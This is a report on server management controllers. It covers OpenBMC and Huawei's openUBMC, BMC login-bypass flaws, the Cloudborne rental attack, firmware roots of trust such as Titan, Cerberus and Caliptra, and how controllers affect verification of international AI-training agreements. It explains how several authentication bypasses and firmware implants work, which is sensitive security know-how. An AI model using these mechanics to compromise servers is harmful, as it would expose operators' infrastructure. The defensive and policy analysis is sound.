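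In a DGX GB200 rack, the compute trays, network cards and switches all have controllers on one management network, so one infected controller might be able to attack the others. Moore recommends giving each controller its own virtual network, which would let the head node reach all the controllers while stopping them from reaching each other. This takes more work to set up for 60 or more ports per rack, but software can do most of it.

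Companies that rent out whole servers also have to limit what each customer can send from the host to the BMC. On the DGX B300, the host and BMC can also communicate over an internal network connection, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. Moore advises owners to disable the older IPMI channel between them, and notes that rental companies already do so.

He also advises turning off IPMI on the network and using only Redfish, which would remove the checksum weakness and most of the new login flaws. But Redfish also has problems. He found it at 84,765 addresses in his public scan, about twice as many as IPMI. He also found a flaw in one vendor's web software that lets a stranger take full control of the controller without logging in.

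## OpenBMC: open-source firmware as a way to remove vendor control

OpenBMC, which NVIDIA's newer racks appear to run, is open-source firmware, so anyone can read its code, change it and build their own version. An owner who distrusts a server maker could in principle replace the maker's firmware with a version they built and checked themselves. But most servers run only firmware signed by their maker, so having the code does not give the owner control of the machine.

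### Two projects with one name

In 2014 Facebook was developing a network switch called Wedge, which needed a management controller. According to Facebook's *Birth of “OpenBMC”*, new requirements for the controller's software kept causing delays, so four engineers wrote their own at a company hackathon. Within 24 hours they had a version that could accept remote logins, change the fan speed, switch on the main processor and blink some lights. Eight months later Facebook was using the finished software in production, and it published the code.

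IBM and the hosting company Rackspace began a similar project in 2015 and also called it OpenBMC. JessFraz, in *Commit to Memory*, reports that the two projects merged, with Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Google and Facebook as the founding organisations. IBM gave its code to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects (Zemlin, 2018, *OpenBMC Project Community Comes Together at The Linux Foundation*).

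Facebook complained about delay and did not suggest that its suppliers were untrustworthy. OpenBMC's founders wanted firmware they could change quickly, which is a different aim from protecting an owner against its supplier.

### How OpenBMC works and who uses it

OpenBMC is a small Linux system. A bootloader called U-Boot starts the Linux kernel, and the kernel starts separate programs called services. One service might read the temperature sensors while another handles IPMI logins from the network. The services exchange messages through D-Bus, a standard Linux messaging system.

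A server maker chooses the services it needs and adds a description of its board, such as which sensor is on which wire. It then builds the firmware image with the Yocto Project's tools, which compile each program from source and pack the results into one file. An owner who can build the image can also leave services out. For example, an owner who uses only Redfish could omit the network IPMI service, which has had the worst of OpenBMC's known flaws.

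According to Kerner, OpenBMC's users include Intel and Google, and it also runs on Supermicro's newest generation of servers and NVIDIA's BlueField cards. Moore adds Dell and the Chinese company H3C, and thinks OpenBMC "appears to be the future". IBM ships it on its Power servers. Cloudflare, whose network spans more than 270 cities, said it was moving to OpenBMC because its suppliers' proprietary firmware was less transparent and harder to maintain.

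These users have very different amounts of control. Cloudflare has manufacturers build servers to its own specifications, so it can choose the firmware before the factory makes the board. A company that buys one Supermicro server gets Supermicro's edition of OpenBMC, signed by Supermicro.

### Reading the source

Anyone can read OpenBMC's code, which saves a reviewer a great deal of work compared with closed firmware. When Moore analysed HPE's iLO 4, his software needed up to 48 gigabytes of memory, and 14 of its 24 runs ran out of memory but still reported success. He could not start iLO's operating system in an emulator, but OpenBMC started in one with all its programs, so he could test its login code while it was running.

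The code in a product may differ from the public OpenBMC code. Much of OpenBMC has a permissive licence, which lets a company add to the code without publishing its additions. The Linux kernel and U-Boot have a stricter licence, which requires a company that ships them to offer its customers the source. A buyer can therefore insist on seeing some of the source but usually has to negotiate for the rest.

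The vendor's additions can be the most powerful part of the firmware. Moore inventoried 1,498 IPMI command entries, from 19 vendors, that affect the host in some way. Of these, 252 reach the host's processor, memory or BIOS flash more or less directly. The command families he highlights are all vendor extensions. His inventory covers closed firmware as well as OpenBMC, but it suggests that a reviewer who reads only the public code could miss the functions that matter most.

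### Building an image

An owner can build a working image for any board described in the public OpenBMC project. For a brand-name server, the owner also needs the vendor's own board files and additions. An image without them might boot but control the fans badly, which could damage a GPU server.

Some companies publish part of what an owner would need. NVIDIA, for example, has published code for reading a GPU's power and temperature, but this is far from everything needed to build the firmware for a GB200 tray. A buyer who wants to build its own firmware should make the complete source a condition of the purchase, because the brand has little reason to supply it afterwards.

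Building its own image would give the owner control over the vendor channel. If a brand's edition included a cloud client like Dell's, the owner could remove it instead of trusting a setting to turn it off. The owner could also change unsafe defaults. For example, commands from the host carry administrator rights by default, but the owner could turn on OpenBMC's filter to restrict them to an approved list.

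### Matching the source to the running firmware

A reviewer who has read the source still needs to know whether the controller runs it. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. If the firmware's build is reproducible, the reviewer can build it, compare its hash with that of the vendor's file, and be confident that the vendor added nothing.

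Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may write the date or a folder name into the program, or two computers may pack the same files in different orders. The Yocto Project's developers test their core packages for such differences, but they cannot test code that a server maker keeps private. The reviewer also has to leave the signature out of the comparison, since only the vendor can create it.

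Customers could confirm which source code a product's firmware was built from only if the vendor published the exact source, tools and settings behind each release. Vendors more commonly publish a hash of the finished file. IBM similarly tells customers to check the integrity of firmware images and install them only from trusted sources, in its advice on a flaw in its OpenBMC update process described in Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026). These checks show that a file came from IBM but not which source code IBM used to make it.

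Even a perfect match verifies only the firmware file. To confirm that the server contains that file, someone must also read the controller's flash with separate equipment or use an independent checking chip. An owner who built and installed the image may be willing to skip this step, but a government verifying the server could not.

If two reviewers use the same tampered compiler, it can add the same hidden code to both builds, and the hashes will still match. To guard against this, they can build the compiler from source with an unrelated compiler and check that the result behaves identically to the one they used. This is slow, but they only need to do it once for each version of the compiler.

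### Signing with the owner's key

To install its own build, the owner has to get it past the running firmware, which checks updates with a public key stored in flash. On a board with a root of trust, the chip also checks the first bootloader at startup, using a key or key fingerprint that the manufacturer has usually written into permanent memory.

The owner can replace the key in flash by installing an image that contains a new one, but the old key's holder has to sign that image. The owner could also rewrite the flash with separate equipment. Neither method changes the key in permanent memory. If the brand put its own key there, the chip will reject a bootloader the owner signed.

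A large company that commissions its own boards can have the factory install the company's key. An ordinary server will probably accept only the brand's key unless the brand promises otherwise in writing. Binarly ran its own firmware on Supermicro's X12STL-F, but only because Supermicro had left the board's root of trust disabled. An owner could install OpenBMC on such a board in the same way, but so could anyone else with a few minutes of physical access.

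Holding the signing key also makes the owner responsible for it. An owner that loses the key may be unable to update its servers, and anyone who steals it can sign an implant for all of them. Facebook or Google can afford a team to look after the key, but a company with 50 servers may well be safer leaving the job to Supermicro.

Under a monitoring agreement, an owner-held key would suit the monitored state much better than the verifying state. The operator could block the vendor's access, and it could load altered firmware without exploiting a flaw because its own signature would be valid.

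### What stays closed

Even an owner with its own key depends on code it cannot replace. When an ASPEED chip receives power, it first runs a small program that ASPEED built into the silicon. That program loads U-Boot and, if the root of trust is on, checks U-Boot's signature. OpenBMC starts only after this, so changes to OpenBMC cannot correct a mistake in that program.

The chip's design also remains closed. An owner can read the source code to check that OpenBMC closes the bridges that caused Pantsdown, but cannot check whether the chip has a bridge that ASPEED left out of the manual.

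The OpenPOWER Foundation, an industry group for IBM's POWER processor design, has also tried to open this layer. Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation to showcase LibreBMC, a fully open-source POWER-based BMC* describes a controller with open hardware designs that runs OpenBMC. Its processor, Microwatt, is a softcore, a design that an engineer can load onto a programmable chip. Such a chip is harder to sabotage in advance because its maker does not know where each part of the processor will be. The owner still has to trust the chip's maker to some extent, and a demonstration at an industry meeting is far from a product that server makers buy in large numbers.

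LibreBMC also follows an industry standard for putting the controller on a separate module instead of soldering it to the motherboard. If server makers adopted such modules widely, an owner could replace the controller without replacing the server, although the new controller would still need firmware that supported the rest of the board.

### The login flaw of 2021

In September 2021 Google's security researchers disclosed CVE-2021-39296, which had the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2021 39296*, specially made IPMI messages could bypass the login in OpenBMC 2.9 and give an attacker full control. The attacker needed only a network connection to the controller.

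The flaw was in phosphor-net-ipmid, the service that handles IPMI logins from the network. In an IPMI session, the sender marks each message to show whether it is encrypted and whether it includes an authentication code. The controller should compare these marks with what the two sides agreed at the start of the session, and reject any message that lacks an agreed authentication code. Moore groups the 2021 flaw with others in which the controller accepts the marks without checking them, so an attacker can avoid a check by marking a message as not subject to it.

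OpenBMC's developers fixed the flaw with five changes that are still in the code. Owners of finished products had to wait for their brand's update, as AMI's customers did with MegaRAC. Exein's *Data Center* estimates that such a fix takes months, and sometimes more than a year, to reach a whole fleet, though Exein sells security software and may be inclined to stress the delay.

### The default key of 2026

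Moore found another way past the same login in 2026. At login, the client names an account and requests a privilege level, such as user or administrator. Later it must send an HMAC checksum, whose key should be the account's password. OpenBMC gave each new session a default key and replaced it with the real password during the login. If the client requested a privilege level that does not exist, OpenBMC never made the replacement. Kerner explains that the session then used the default key, which is built into OpenBMC's code. An attacker who knew that key could calculate a matching checksum and log in as any user, including an administrator.

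The calculation was correct, as it was in Supermicro's flawed signature check, but the controller did it with the wrong key.

The attack may be slower on some products. Moore's scanner includes an optional search for the OpenBMC key that tries 5 to 15 candidates per second and takes an hour or more per controller, which suggests that part of the key varies between machines or versions. An hour's delay does little to protect a server that stays on for months, although an owner watching for repeated failed logins might notice the attempt.

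A second OpenBMC flaw lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights. The user repeats part of the login on a session that is already open, and the controller assigns the session to a different account.

Kerner described the flaws in Moore's study as largely unpatched in August. Moore's company, runZero, published details of the OpenBMC flaws on 15 September and rated them critical. Some affected products may still lack a fix, because runZero releases details when a vendor's deadline expires, whether or not the vendor has finished. Owners should treat an OpenBMC controller as vulnerable until its brand confirms a fix for that model. They can also test it with Moore's scanner, which checks for the default-key flaw, or turn off IPMI on the network.

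According to IBM's *Security Bulletin*, a separate flaw (CVE-2026-7868) let a user with a read-only account on some Power servers become an administrator through the controller's web interface. IBM fixed it in firmware version FW1110.30. The bulletin names the product as "OPENBMC" but lists only IBM's version numbers, so the owner of a different OpenBMC server cannot use it to tell whether the flaw is in the shared code. A specialist with the source code for both editions could probably find out in a day.

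### Easier to audit, with a wider reach

OpenBMC's record gives limited support to the common argument that open-source code is safer because many people can inspect it. Outsiders found the flaws, and the project fixed the 2021 one in public. But another complete bypass of the network login went unreported until 2026, even though the login is one of the most exposed parts of the firmware and Google's discovery should have drawn attention to it. Apparently, very few of the people who could have read the code in that time did so carefully enough.

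Moore also found login bypasses in the closed products, including the one through Supermicro's fixed password. OpenBMC looks safer than Supermicro's closed firmware in at least one respect, because it encrypts stored IPMI passwords with a separate key on each controller, while Supermicro put the same key in its firmware for a whole family of products.

Kerner points out that one OpenBMC flaw can affect products from Supermicro, NVIDIA and Google. This risk comes from sharing code and has little to do with whether the code is public. AMI's MegaRAC is closed-source, and its flaws spread across more than a dozen brands in the same way.

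Publishing the code creates one extra danger, because each fix shows attackers what was wrong. They can study the change on the day it appears, while most owners wait months for their server vendor's update. An owner that builds and signs its own firmware can install the fix within days. The companies that helped create OpenBMC are therefore in a much better position than an ordinary buyer of an OpenBMC server.

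### Huawei's openUBMC

China has a parallel project, openUBMC, which began with Huawei. Huawei has developed servers since 2003 and presents the project as a way to pool the industry's expertise. openUBMC has its own technical committee and releases several versions a year, most recently 26.09. It uses the Mulan Permissive Software License, a Chinese equivalent of the permissive licences common in the West.

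openUBMC may be less open than its name suggests. The project's description on the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode says that Kunpeng, Huawei's server processor business, supplies the operating system and framework as companion releases with open interfaces (openUBMC also offers developers a standard kit for writing their own components). An open interface tells a developer how to use a program, but it does not show how the program works. If Kunpeng delivers these parts only as finished machine code, an outside reviewer cannot read the layer on which everything else runs.

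It is still far easier to examine than Huawei's older, encrypted firmware, and Moore found a serious flaw in version 26.06. The firmware included a default key for SNMP, a standard protocol for monitoring equipment over a network. Anyone with this key had full administrator rights and could restart the system or start a firmware upgrade. The key kept working after the owner changed the administrator's password.

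A foreign government might call such a key a backdoor, and Huawei could reasonably reply that American and Taiwanese firms have also left default keys and passwords in their products. Reading the code can show that the key exists and what it gives access to, but seldom why someone put it there. The owner's remedy is to remove the key and check that it no longer works, whether it was a deliberate backdoor or a leftover default.

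### One image for two states

Two states that distrusted each other could try to agree on a single controller image. Each state's specialists would read the same agreed version of the source code, build it in their own laboratory, and compare hashes with the other side. If the hashes matched, neither state would have to rely on the other's build or on a server brand's list of approved firmware.

Whether the two sides started from OpenBMC or openUBMC would matter less than it might seem, because they would be reviewing a fixed copy that neither project could change later. OpenBMC is probably the easier choice, since companies in both the United States and China already use it and it does not depend on Kunpeng's companion releases.

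They would also have to decide who signs the image. If the monitored state held the key, it could sign an altered version, and if the verifying state held it, it could do the same to spy on the cluster. They could instead divide the key. In RSA, a common signature method, the signature on an image is

S = hᵈ mod N,

where h is a number derived from the image's hash, N is public and d is the secret key. Suppose that one state holds d₁ and the other holds d₂, with d₁ + d₂ = d. Each raises h to the power of its own share, and they multiply the results:

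h^(d₁) × h^(d₂) = h^(d₁ + d₂) = hᵈ (mod N).

The product is an ordinary signature, so a controller that already checks RSA signatures needs no new hardware. Neither state can produce the signature alone. The two states would have to create the shares without either learning all of d, which cryptographers know how to do. They would also have to watch the factory write the matching public key into each chip.

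The two login flaws suggest that such a review would have limits. Government specialists would probably read the code more carefully than volunteers do, but they could still miss a mistake that appears only when a client asks for a privilege level that does not exist. A state that found such a mistake might keep quiet and use it against the other state's cluster. It would have less reason to do so if both states ran the same image, because its own cluster would have the flaw too. The states could reduce the risk further by leaving out the network IPMI service and anything else they did not need.

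The plan would be much harder to carry out on existing AI servers. The different controllers in a GB200 rack would need several firmware images, and NVIDIA's package for the GPU boards also contains closed GPU firmware. Replacing any of this would require NVIDIA's source code and keys. New servers built for the agreement would be better candidates, provided the manufacturer accepted the terms before production began.

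The two states would also need a rule for urgent repairs. When someone publishes a new flaw, the monitored state will want to install a fix immediately, while the verifying state will want time to review the code. If the signing key is divided between them, either could delay the fix by refusing to sign. The agreement could let the operator disconnect the controllers from the network in the meantime, as long as the inspectors had another way to collect their evidence.

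## Independent chips that check the controller: Titan, Cerberus and Caliptra

An owner that builds and signs its own controller firmware still must check that each server is running it. This is especially hard for companies that rent out whole servers, because any customer could alter the controller from the host. In February 2019 Eclypsium showed that such an alteration could survive into the next customer's rental at IBM, a problem it named Cloudborne. Google and Microsoft had already begun designing separate chips to check a controller's firmware.

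### The Cloudborne test

Eclypsium chose SoftLayer, part of IBM's cloud business, because its servers were easy to get, and then noticed that it used Supermicro machines the researchers knew were vulnerable. They rented one in a data centre that seemed to have few machines of that type, which improved their chances of getting the same one back. The server's controller had the latest firmware listed on Supermicro's website. They noted the server's serial numbers, copied the firmware, and changed a single bit in a comment in one of its text files, which had no effect but let them recognise the altered firmware later. They installed it with an update tool, added an administrator account to the controller, and returned the server to IBM.

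They then rented more servers through a different customer account until they got the same machine again. IBM had removed the extra administrator account, but the controller still had the altered bit, its old logs and the same main password. A new customer could therefore read about the previous customer's activity, and the previous customer might still know the password.

Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM in September 2018. IBM published its reply on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium released the research. The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) quotes IBM as saying that it had begun rewriting every controller's firmware between customers, even if the controller reported a current version, as well as erasing the logs and generating new passwords. IBM said it had found no sign of malicious use.

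IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media, IBM argued that a controller has little processing power and memory, and that each customer's controllers were on a separate private network. Neither point is very reassuring, because an implant needs little computing power to switch a server off or start it from another disk, and a private network does not remove an implant that is already on the server when the customer receives it. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to IBM's hardware on the morning of 26 February, so IBM may not have applied the new procedure everywhere by then.

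IBM's remedy works only if the controller installs the new firmware. An implant could fake the installation, as iLOBleed did on HPE servers. A technician could rewrite the flash memory with separate equipment, but a cloud company can't practically do that for thousands of servers every time a customer leaves.

### How a separate chip checks the controller

A more practical method is to put a small chip between the controller and its flash. The controller normally reads its firmware over a few wires called an SPI bus, and the extra chip can block or inspect that traffic. Google's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, describes how the company's Titan chip protects another processor, which can be a management controller, a main processor or an AI accelerator. For a management controller, the steps are:

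1. When the server receives power, Titan holds the controller in reset, so the controller cannot run any code.
2. Titan starts from permanent code in its own silicon. This code tests Titan's memory for tampering, checks the signature on Titan's own firmware and loads it.
3. Titan reads the controller's flash and checks the signature on the firmware there. The controller cannot read the flash until the check succeeds.
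4. Titan releases the controller from reset, and the controller starts.
5. Whenever someone updates the controller's firmware, Titan checks the signature again and allows only genuine images onto the flash.

If the firmware is damaged, the server also needs a way to restore a good copy. Google says its latest boards can rebuild all of a machine's firmware from one working Titan chip.

Titan finishes the startup check before any of the controller's firmware runs, so an implant on the flash cannot fake it. This is the main advantage over querying the controller for its firmware version.

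A chip like Titan would probably have stopped the Cloudborne change at the update check if the signature covered the altered text file. On one Supermicro board, the startup check covered only the bootloader. The chip would not have erased the logs or replaced the password, because these differ from server to server and a firmware signature cannot cover them. A rental company would still have to clear the logs and reset the password itself.

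Google also needs to know that the Titan chip is genuine. During manufacture, each chip generates a random secret and stores it permanently. It derives a pair of keys from the secret and releases only the public key, which Google records in a database. The machine that programs the chip never receives the secret, and no one is in the room. When a server joins Google's network, Google can check the chip's key against the database, and a counterfeit chip should fail the check.

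### The US guidelines on firmware

The US standards agency, NIST, published guidelines for this kind of safeguard in May 2018 as SP 800-193. They cover a server's main startup firmware and the firmware in its other parts, including management controllers, disks, network cards and GPUs. The public draft, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), divides the task into protection, detection and recovery. Titan's check on updates is an example of protection, and its check at startup is an example of detection. Recovery means restoring a good copy of the firmware. *Firmware Resiliency*, part of a specification from the open-source firmware project OpenPRoT, uses the same division.

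According to the draft, a server is "protected" if its essential parts keep unauthorised firmware out, "recoverable" if they can detect and repair damage, and "resilient" if they do all of this. A buyer told that a server follows SP 800-193 should ask which of the three the seller means. A controller without its own root of trust can rely on another chip, but that chip has to follow the guidelines too.

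The draft also distinguishes authentic updates from authorised ones. An update is authentic if it comes from the manufacturer and nobody has altered it, and authorised if someone with the right to approve its installation, typically the owner, has done so. A signature check normally covers only authenticity. Dell's Connectivity Client, for example, can install an authentic new version of itself without the owner approving that version.

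If the chip automatically restores the same firmware version that the attacker exploited, the attacker can break in again, and the server may go through repeated cycles of attack and repair. Recovery can also overwrite evidence of the attack. Regenscheid recommends keeping a copy of the altered firmware where practical, which would help an owner find out what an implant did before the repair.

All these protections depend on the root of trust, and according to the draft, nobody can detect its misbehaviour. The draft makes the root of trust's manufacturer responsible for making sure it is trustworthy. So an owner who adds a checking chip because it distrusts the controller's manufacturer has to decide whether it trusts the chip's manufacturer more.

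### Titan

Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014 for its own data centres. It signs Titan's firmware with a key that it keeps offline and that no employee can use alone. Google also signs the firmware of the processors that Titan protects, so a server brand's signature alone is not enough to install firmware on a controller behind Titan.

Titan can also revoke old firmware, so that an attacker cannot reinstall a genuine release with a known flaw. Gazet and colleagues found no such ability in HPE's iLO 5 hardware.

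Google still uses some servers designed by other companies, such as those behind its X4 rental service. Google's own processors relay the management traffic on these servers, so Google does not depend on the designer's login or network security. This limits both an outsider who finds a flaw in the login and a vendor who wants to reach its controller over the network.

Titan was a proprietary design when Microsoft announced Cerberus, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip*. Google has since worked with lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company, and other partners on OpenTitan, whose design anyone can read. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) said that the company was working to put OpenTitan in its data centres and expected to deploy it later that year. Most of Google's servers presumably still had older Titan chips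 then.

### Cerberus

Microsoft's chip, Cerberus, also sits between the processors and their flash. It checks the firmware before startup and monitors access to the flash while the server runs. Microsoft intended Cerberus to become an open industry standard and published a specification. The specification at first covered only firmware on the motherboard, but Microsoft also wanted to protect network cards and other parts.

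Microsoft uses Cerberus in its Azure cloud servers. According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, each chip has an identity certificate that leads back to a Microsoft certificate authority. Other companies can read the specification, but Microsoft decides which chips count as genuine in Azure.

When Microsoft announced Cerberus in November 2017, it described the chip as compliant with NIST SP 800-193. NIST didn't finish those guidelines until six months later, so the claim, which was Microsoft's own assessment, could only have referred to the draft.

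### Caliptra

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip designers can build into a larger chip, such as a main processor, a GPU or a management controller. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched the project in 2022 and published the design. Caliptra lets the larger chip attest which firmware it has loaded.

Putting this circuitry inside the controller avoids a weakness of Titan and Cerberus. Google acknowledges that an attacker can bypass a separate chip by tampering with the SPI bus. A device like Hudson's, on the wire between Titan and the controller, could change the firmware after Titan had approved it. The same device should not be able to bypass a check made inside the controller after the firmware arrives.

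Google uses Caliptra inside large chips and Titan on the board. ASPEED's newest controller, the AST2700, has a built-in root of trust based on Caliptra, and HPE also builds its own root of trust into its controller, the iLO chip. An owner who distrusts ASPEED gains less from Caliptra than from a separate chip by another company, because ASPEED designs the silicon around the checking circuitry. Caliptra's published design lets outsiders look for mistakes, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that the finished chip matches it.

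The company that makes the larger chip normally gives Caliptra its identity and signs its firmware. Caliptra also allows a second signature from the server's owner, which could give a large operator some of the control that Google has with Titan.

| | Titan | Cerberus | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate chip | Separate chip | Circuitry inside a larger chip |
| Designer | Google, with partners for OpenTitan | Microsoft | AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others |
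| Who controls the keys | Google | Microsoft, for chip identities in Azure | Mainly the larger chip's maker |
| Public design | Only for OpenTitan | Public specification | Yes |
| Use in 2026 | Google's data centres | Microsoft's Azure servers | Google's servers and ASPEED's AST2700 |

Google and Microsoft use these chips mainly to protect themselves. A company that buys 50 ordinary servers gets whatever root of trust the server brand supplies, usually with that brand's keys. If it rents servers from Google instead, it is better protected against the previous customer and the server's manufacturer, but it has to trust Google.

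### A controller on a removable card

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has a standard called the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which puts the controller on a small card that an owner can replace separately from the motherboard. The card also carries the controller's flash, the management network port and usually a chip that checks the firmware. It plugs through a standard connector into the motherboard, which holds the main processors and their memory.

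Manufacturers like this arrangement because they can use one controller card in several server models. A cautious owner could also buy the cards from a different supplier and have them delivered separately, so that someone who intercepted the servers would not get the controllers. Inspectors could X-ray a small card more easily than a full motherboard, and the card includes the wires between the controller and its flash, where Hudson attached his device. After a suspected break-in, a technician could fit a new card and keep the old one as evidence.

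A new card still needs firmware that suits the main board, and the server's maker may not share the information needed to write it. Replacing the main controller in a GB200 compute tray would also leave the HMC and the network cards' controllers in place.

The operator can replace the card just as easily, and the replacement could be an altered card. Anyone who needs to rely on a particular card would have to seal it in place or regularly check its cryptographic identity.

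### Attacks after startup

Like the root of trust in iLO 5, these chips do not stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw in genuine firmware while it runs. An attestation report based on the startup check would still look normal. Cerberus keeps monitoring the flash while the server runs, but this does not detect code that exists only in memory.

An owner could remove such code by restarting the controllers regularly, but would still need to fix the flaw or keep intruders away from the controllers.

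The NSA and CISA addressed both in joint guidance on 14 June 2023. They warned that owners often overlook passwords, firmware updates and network separation for these controllers. According to SecurityWeek, they recommended isolating the controllers on a virtual network (VLAN). Network switches use VLANs to keep groups of devices apart even when they share cables.

SecurityWeek reports that the agencies also advised replacing default passwords, limiting who can connect to a controller, checking regularly for updates and monitoring the firmware for changes. They warned that an implant might evade both ordinary security software and attestation by the host's Trusted Platform Module.

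A day earlier, CISA had ordered US civilian federal agencies to reduce the risk from management interfaces on the public internet. The order covers several kinds of equipment, and CISA's *BOD 23-02* (2023) explains how to carry it out. Private companies don't have to follow the order, and in 2026 Lava and runZero still found tens of thousands of exposed controllers.

Network separation would not have prevented the Cloudborne attack, because a customer can also reach the controller from the host without a password. Eclypsium pointed out that the signature check on updates is the only barrier to altered firmware on that route. A company that rents out servers therefore needs a reliable signature check as well as network separation.

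### Harmful code with a valid signature

Titan, Cerberus and Caliptra can verify that firmware comes from an approved source, but not that it is harmless. Microsoft lists "compromised firmware binaries" among the threats that Cerberus helps to counter. The chip can help if someone alters a file after the vendor signs it, but it will accept harmful code that the vendor itself adds if the operator approves the release.

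Operators can reduce this risk by having outside laboratories review manufacturers' firmware, for example through the Open Compute Project's OCP-SAFE programme. Microsoft combines such reviews with a Code Transparency Service, which records firmware releases in a log that nobody can secretly change. If servers accept only releases in this log, a vendor cannot send one customer a special version without leaving evidence.

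The record cannot show whether a release that every customer receives is safe. The reviewers would have to find any harmful code, and they could miss it as easily as AMI's customers missed the MegaRAC login flaw of 2025.

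## What depends on the controller when an AI training cluster is monitored

States that agreed to limit AI training would need evidence about what happens in each other's data centres. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several ways to collect it, mostly by monitoring the GPUs and the network. Every server in a cluster also has a management controller, and some of the evidence would pass through it.

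### How the proposals would check a cluster

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the earliest detailed schemes for monitoring AI training. The GPU's firmware would interrupt the work at random moments, roughly once every ten days, and copy the part of the model's weights that the GPU holds. The GPU would send the copy to the host, which would save it in the owner's storage. The GPU would also compute a hash of the copy and either keep the hash on the chip or sign it and send it to a server that the verifying state trusts.

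The owner would have to keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The verifying state could later pick a hash and ask for the matching weights, along with the record of the run that produced them. The two sides would then rerun parts of the training to check whether the record leads to those weights. States would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a secret stock.

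Shavit still wants inspectors to examine a random sample of GPUs, because an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's signature checks. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector should notice.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) named two violations that a verifying state would look for: unauthorised data centres, and unauthorised training in data centres it knows about. Controllers matter mainly in the second case. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues listed six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work. Verifiers could start using whistleblowers and interviews soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around the technical methods until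 much more research has been done on them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of treaties, spanning five families of possible agreements according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the work began. In the Initiative's view, an ideal scheme would show that a state is complying and protect both sides' most important secrets.

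Newer work tries to do this without any chip that both states have to trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The gateway receives every packet of data that enters or leaves. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header that could hide a message, using random numbers that both states helped to generate.
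2. It releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message either.
3. A processor hashes the contents and sends the verifying state only the hashes.
4. An optical splitter, a simple glass part that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the verifying state receives.
5. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes. The owner puts the original data into a sealed computing facility, which reruns the work and checks that the output is the same.

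Nobody had tested the complete device when Cankaya and colleagues published the design. They thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

Another approach is to slow the connections between groups of GPUs so much that the GPUs can still answer users' questions but cannot train a large model together. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that limits each server tray's connection using a network card with its own processor.

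### What they say about the controller

These authors pay close attention to the GPU's firmware but say little about the server's management controller. Shavit proposes that chipmakers sign only GPU firmware that saves the snapshots, and block older versions that do not. A footnote adds that the chipmaker and the owner could secretly agree on firmware that turns the logging off. Shavit also suggests permanently pairing a GPU that lacks attestation with a host processor that has it. The evidence would then depend on the host and so, by inference, on the controller, which can restart the host and replace its firmware.

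Baker and colleagues, when discussing taps and sensors, concentrate on hidden functions in the monitoring equipment itself. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya omits out-of-band management from a diagram of the data centre's networks "for simplicity". Cankaya also says that every path the verifying state cares about needs at least one tap, which would include the management network if it connects to anything else.

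Cankaya proposes a stricter rule in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. Under it, a state should never trust a processor that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. The paper does not apply this rule to controllers by name. If it did, few states could trust a controller with a Taiwanese chip and American firmware.

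The gateway's designers come closest to addressing this subject. They list GPU temperatures, fan speeds and power-supply readings as data that nobody can verify by repeating a computation, and they want rules to limit how much of it leaves the building. Controllers produce much of this data.

### A cluster of 1,000 servers

Suppose that a monitored state has a cluster of 1,000 servers, each with eight GPUs and at least one management controller. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so together they draw about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. The table shows what each kind of evidence would depend on, inferred from how the parts work.

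| Evidence | Does it pass through the controller? | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory from a remote query | Usually | The controller's firmware |
| Inventory from an inspection | No | The inspectors and their cameras |
| Each server's power readings | Yes | The controller's firmware and sensors |
| Host logs | No, but the controller can take over the host | The host and the controller |
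| GPU attestation | Sometimes | The GPU and its maker |
| Network taps | No | The taps, and whether every cable has one |
| Repeated computation | No | The computers that repeat it |

An inventory is useful because a large training run needs many GPUs with fast connections between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests verifying which GPUs and network parts are connected. The controllers can produce a list in minutes, but altered firmware could falsify it. At ten minutes per server, two inspectors would need about two working weeks to check all 1,000.

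*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates where equipment enters and leaves, which it describes as feasible within two years. Inspectors' cameras inside would show whether anyone added, removed or modified chips. Together with the first count, the gate monitoring and cameras would give the verifying state an inventory that did not depend on the controllers.

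Shavit's inspections would need fewer visits. Suppose that a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations used 314 of the 8,000 GPUs for a year. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 314 GPUs would have saved at least one in the past 30 days. The probability that a randomly chosen GPU holds evidence of the run is then

(314 / 8,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.0373.

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need to examine n GPUs over the year, where

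(1 − 0.0373)ⁿ = 0.1.

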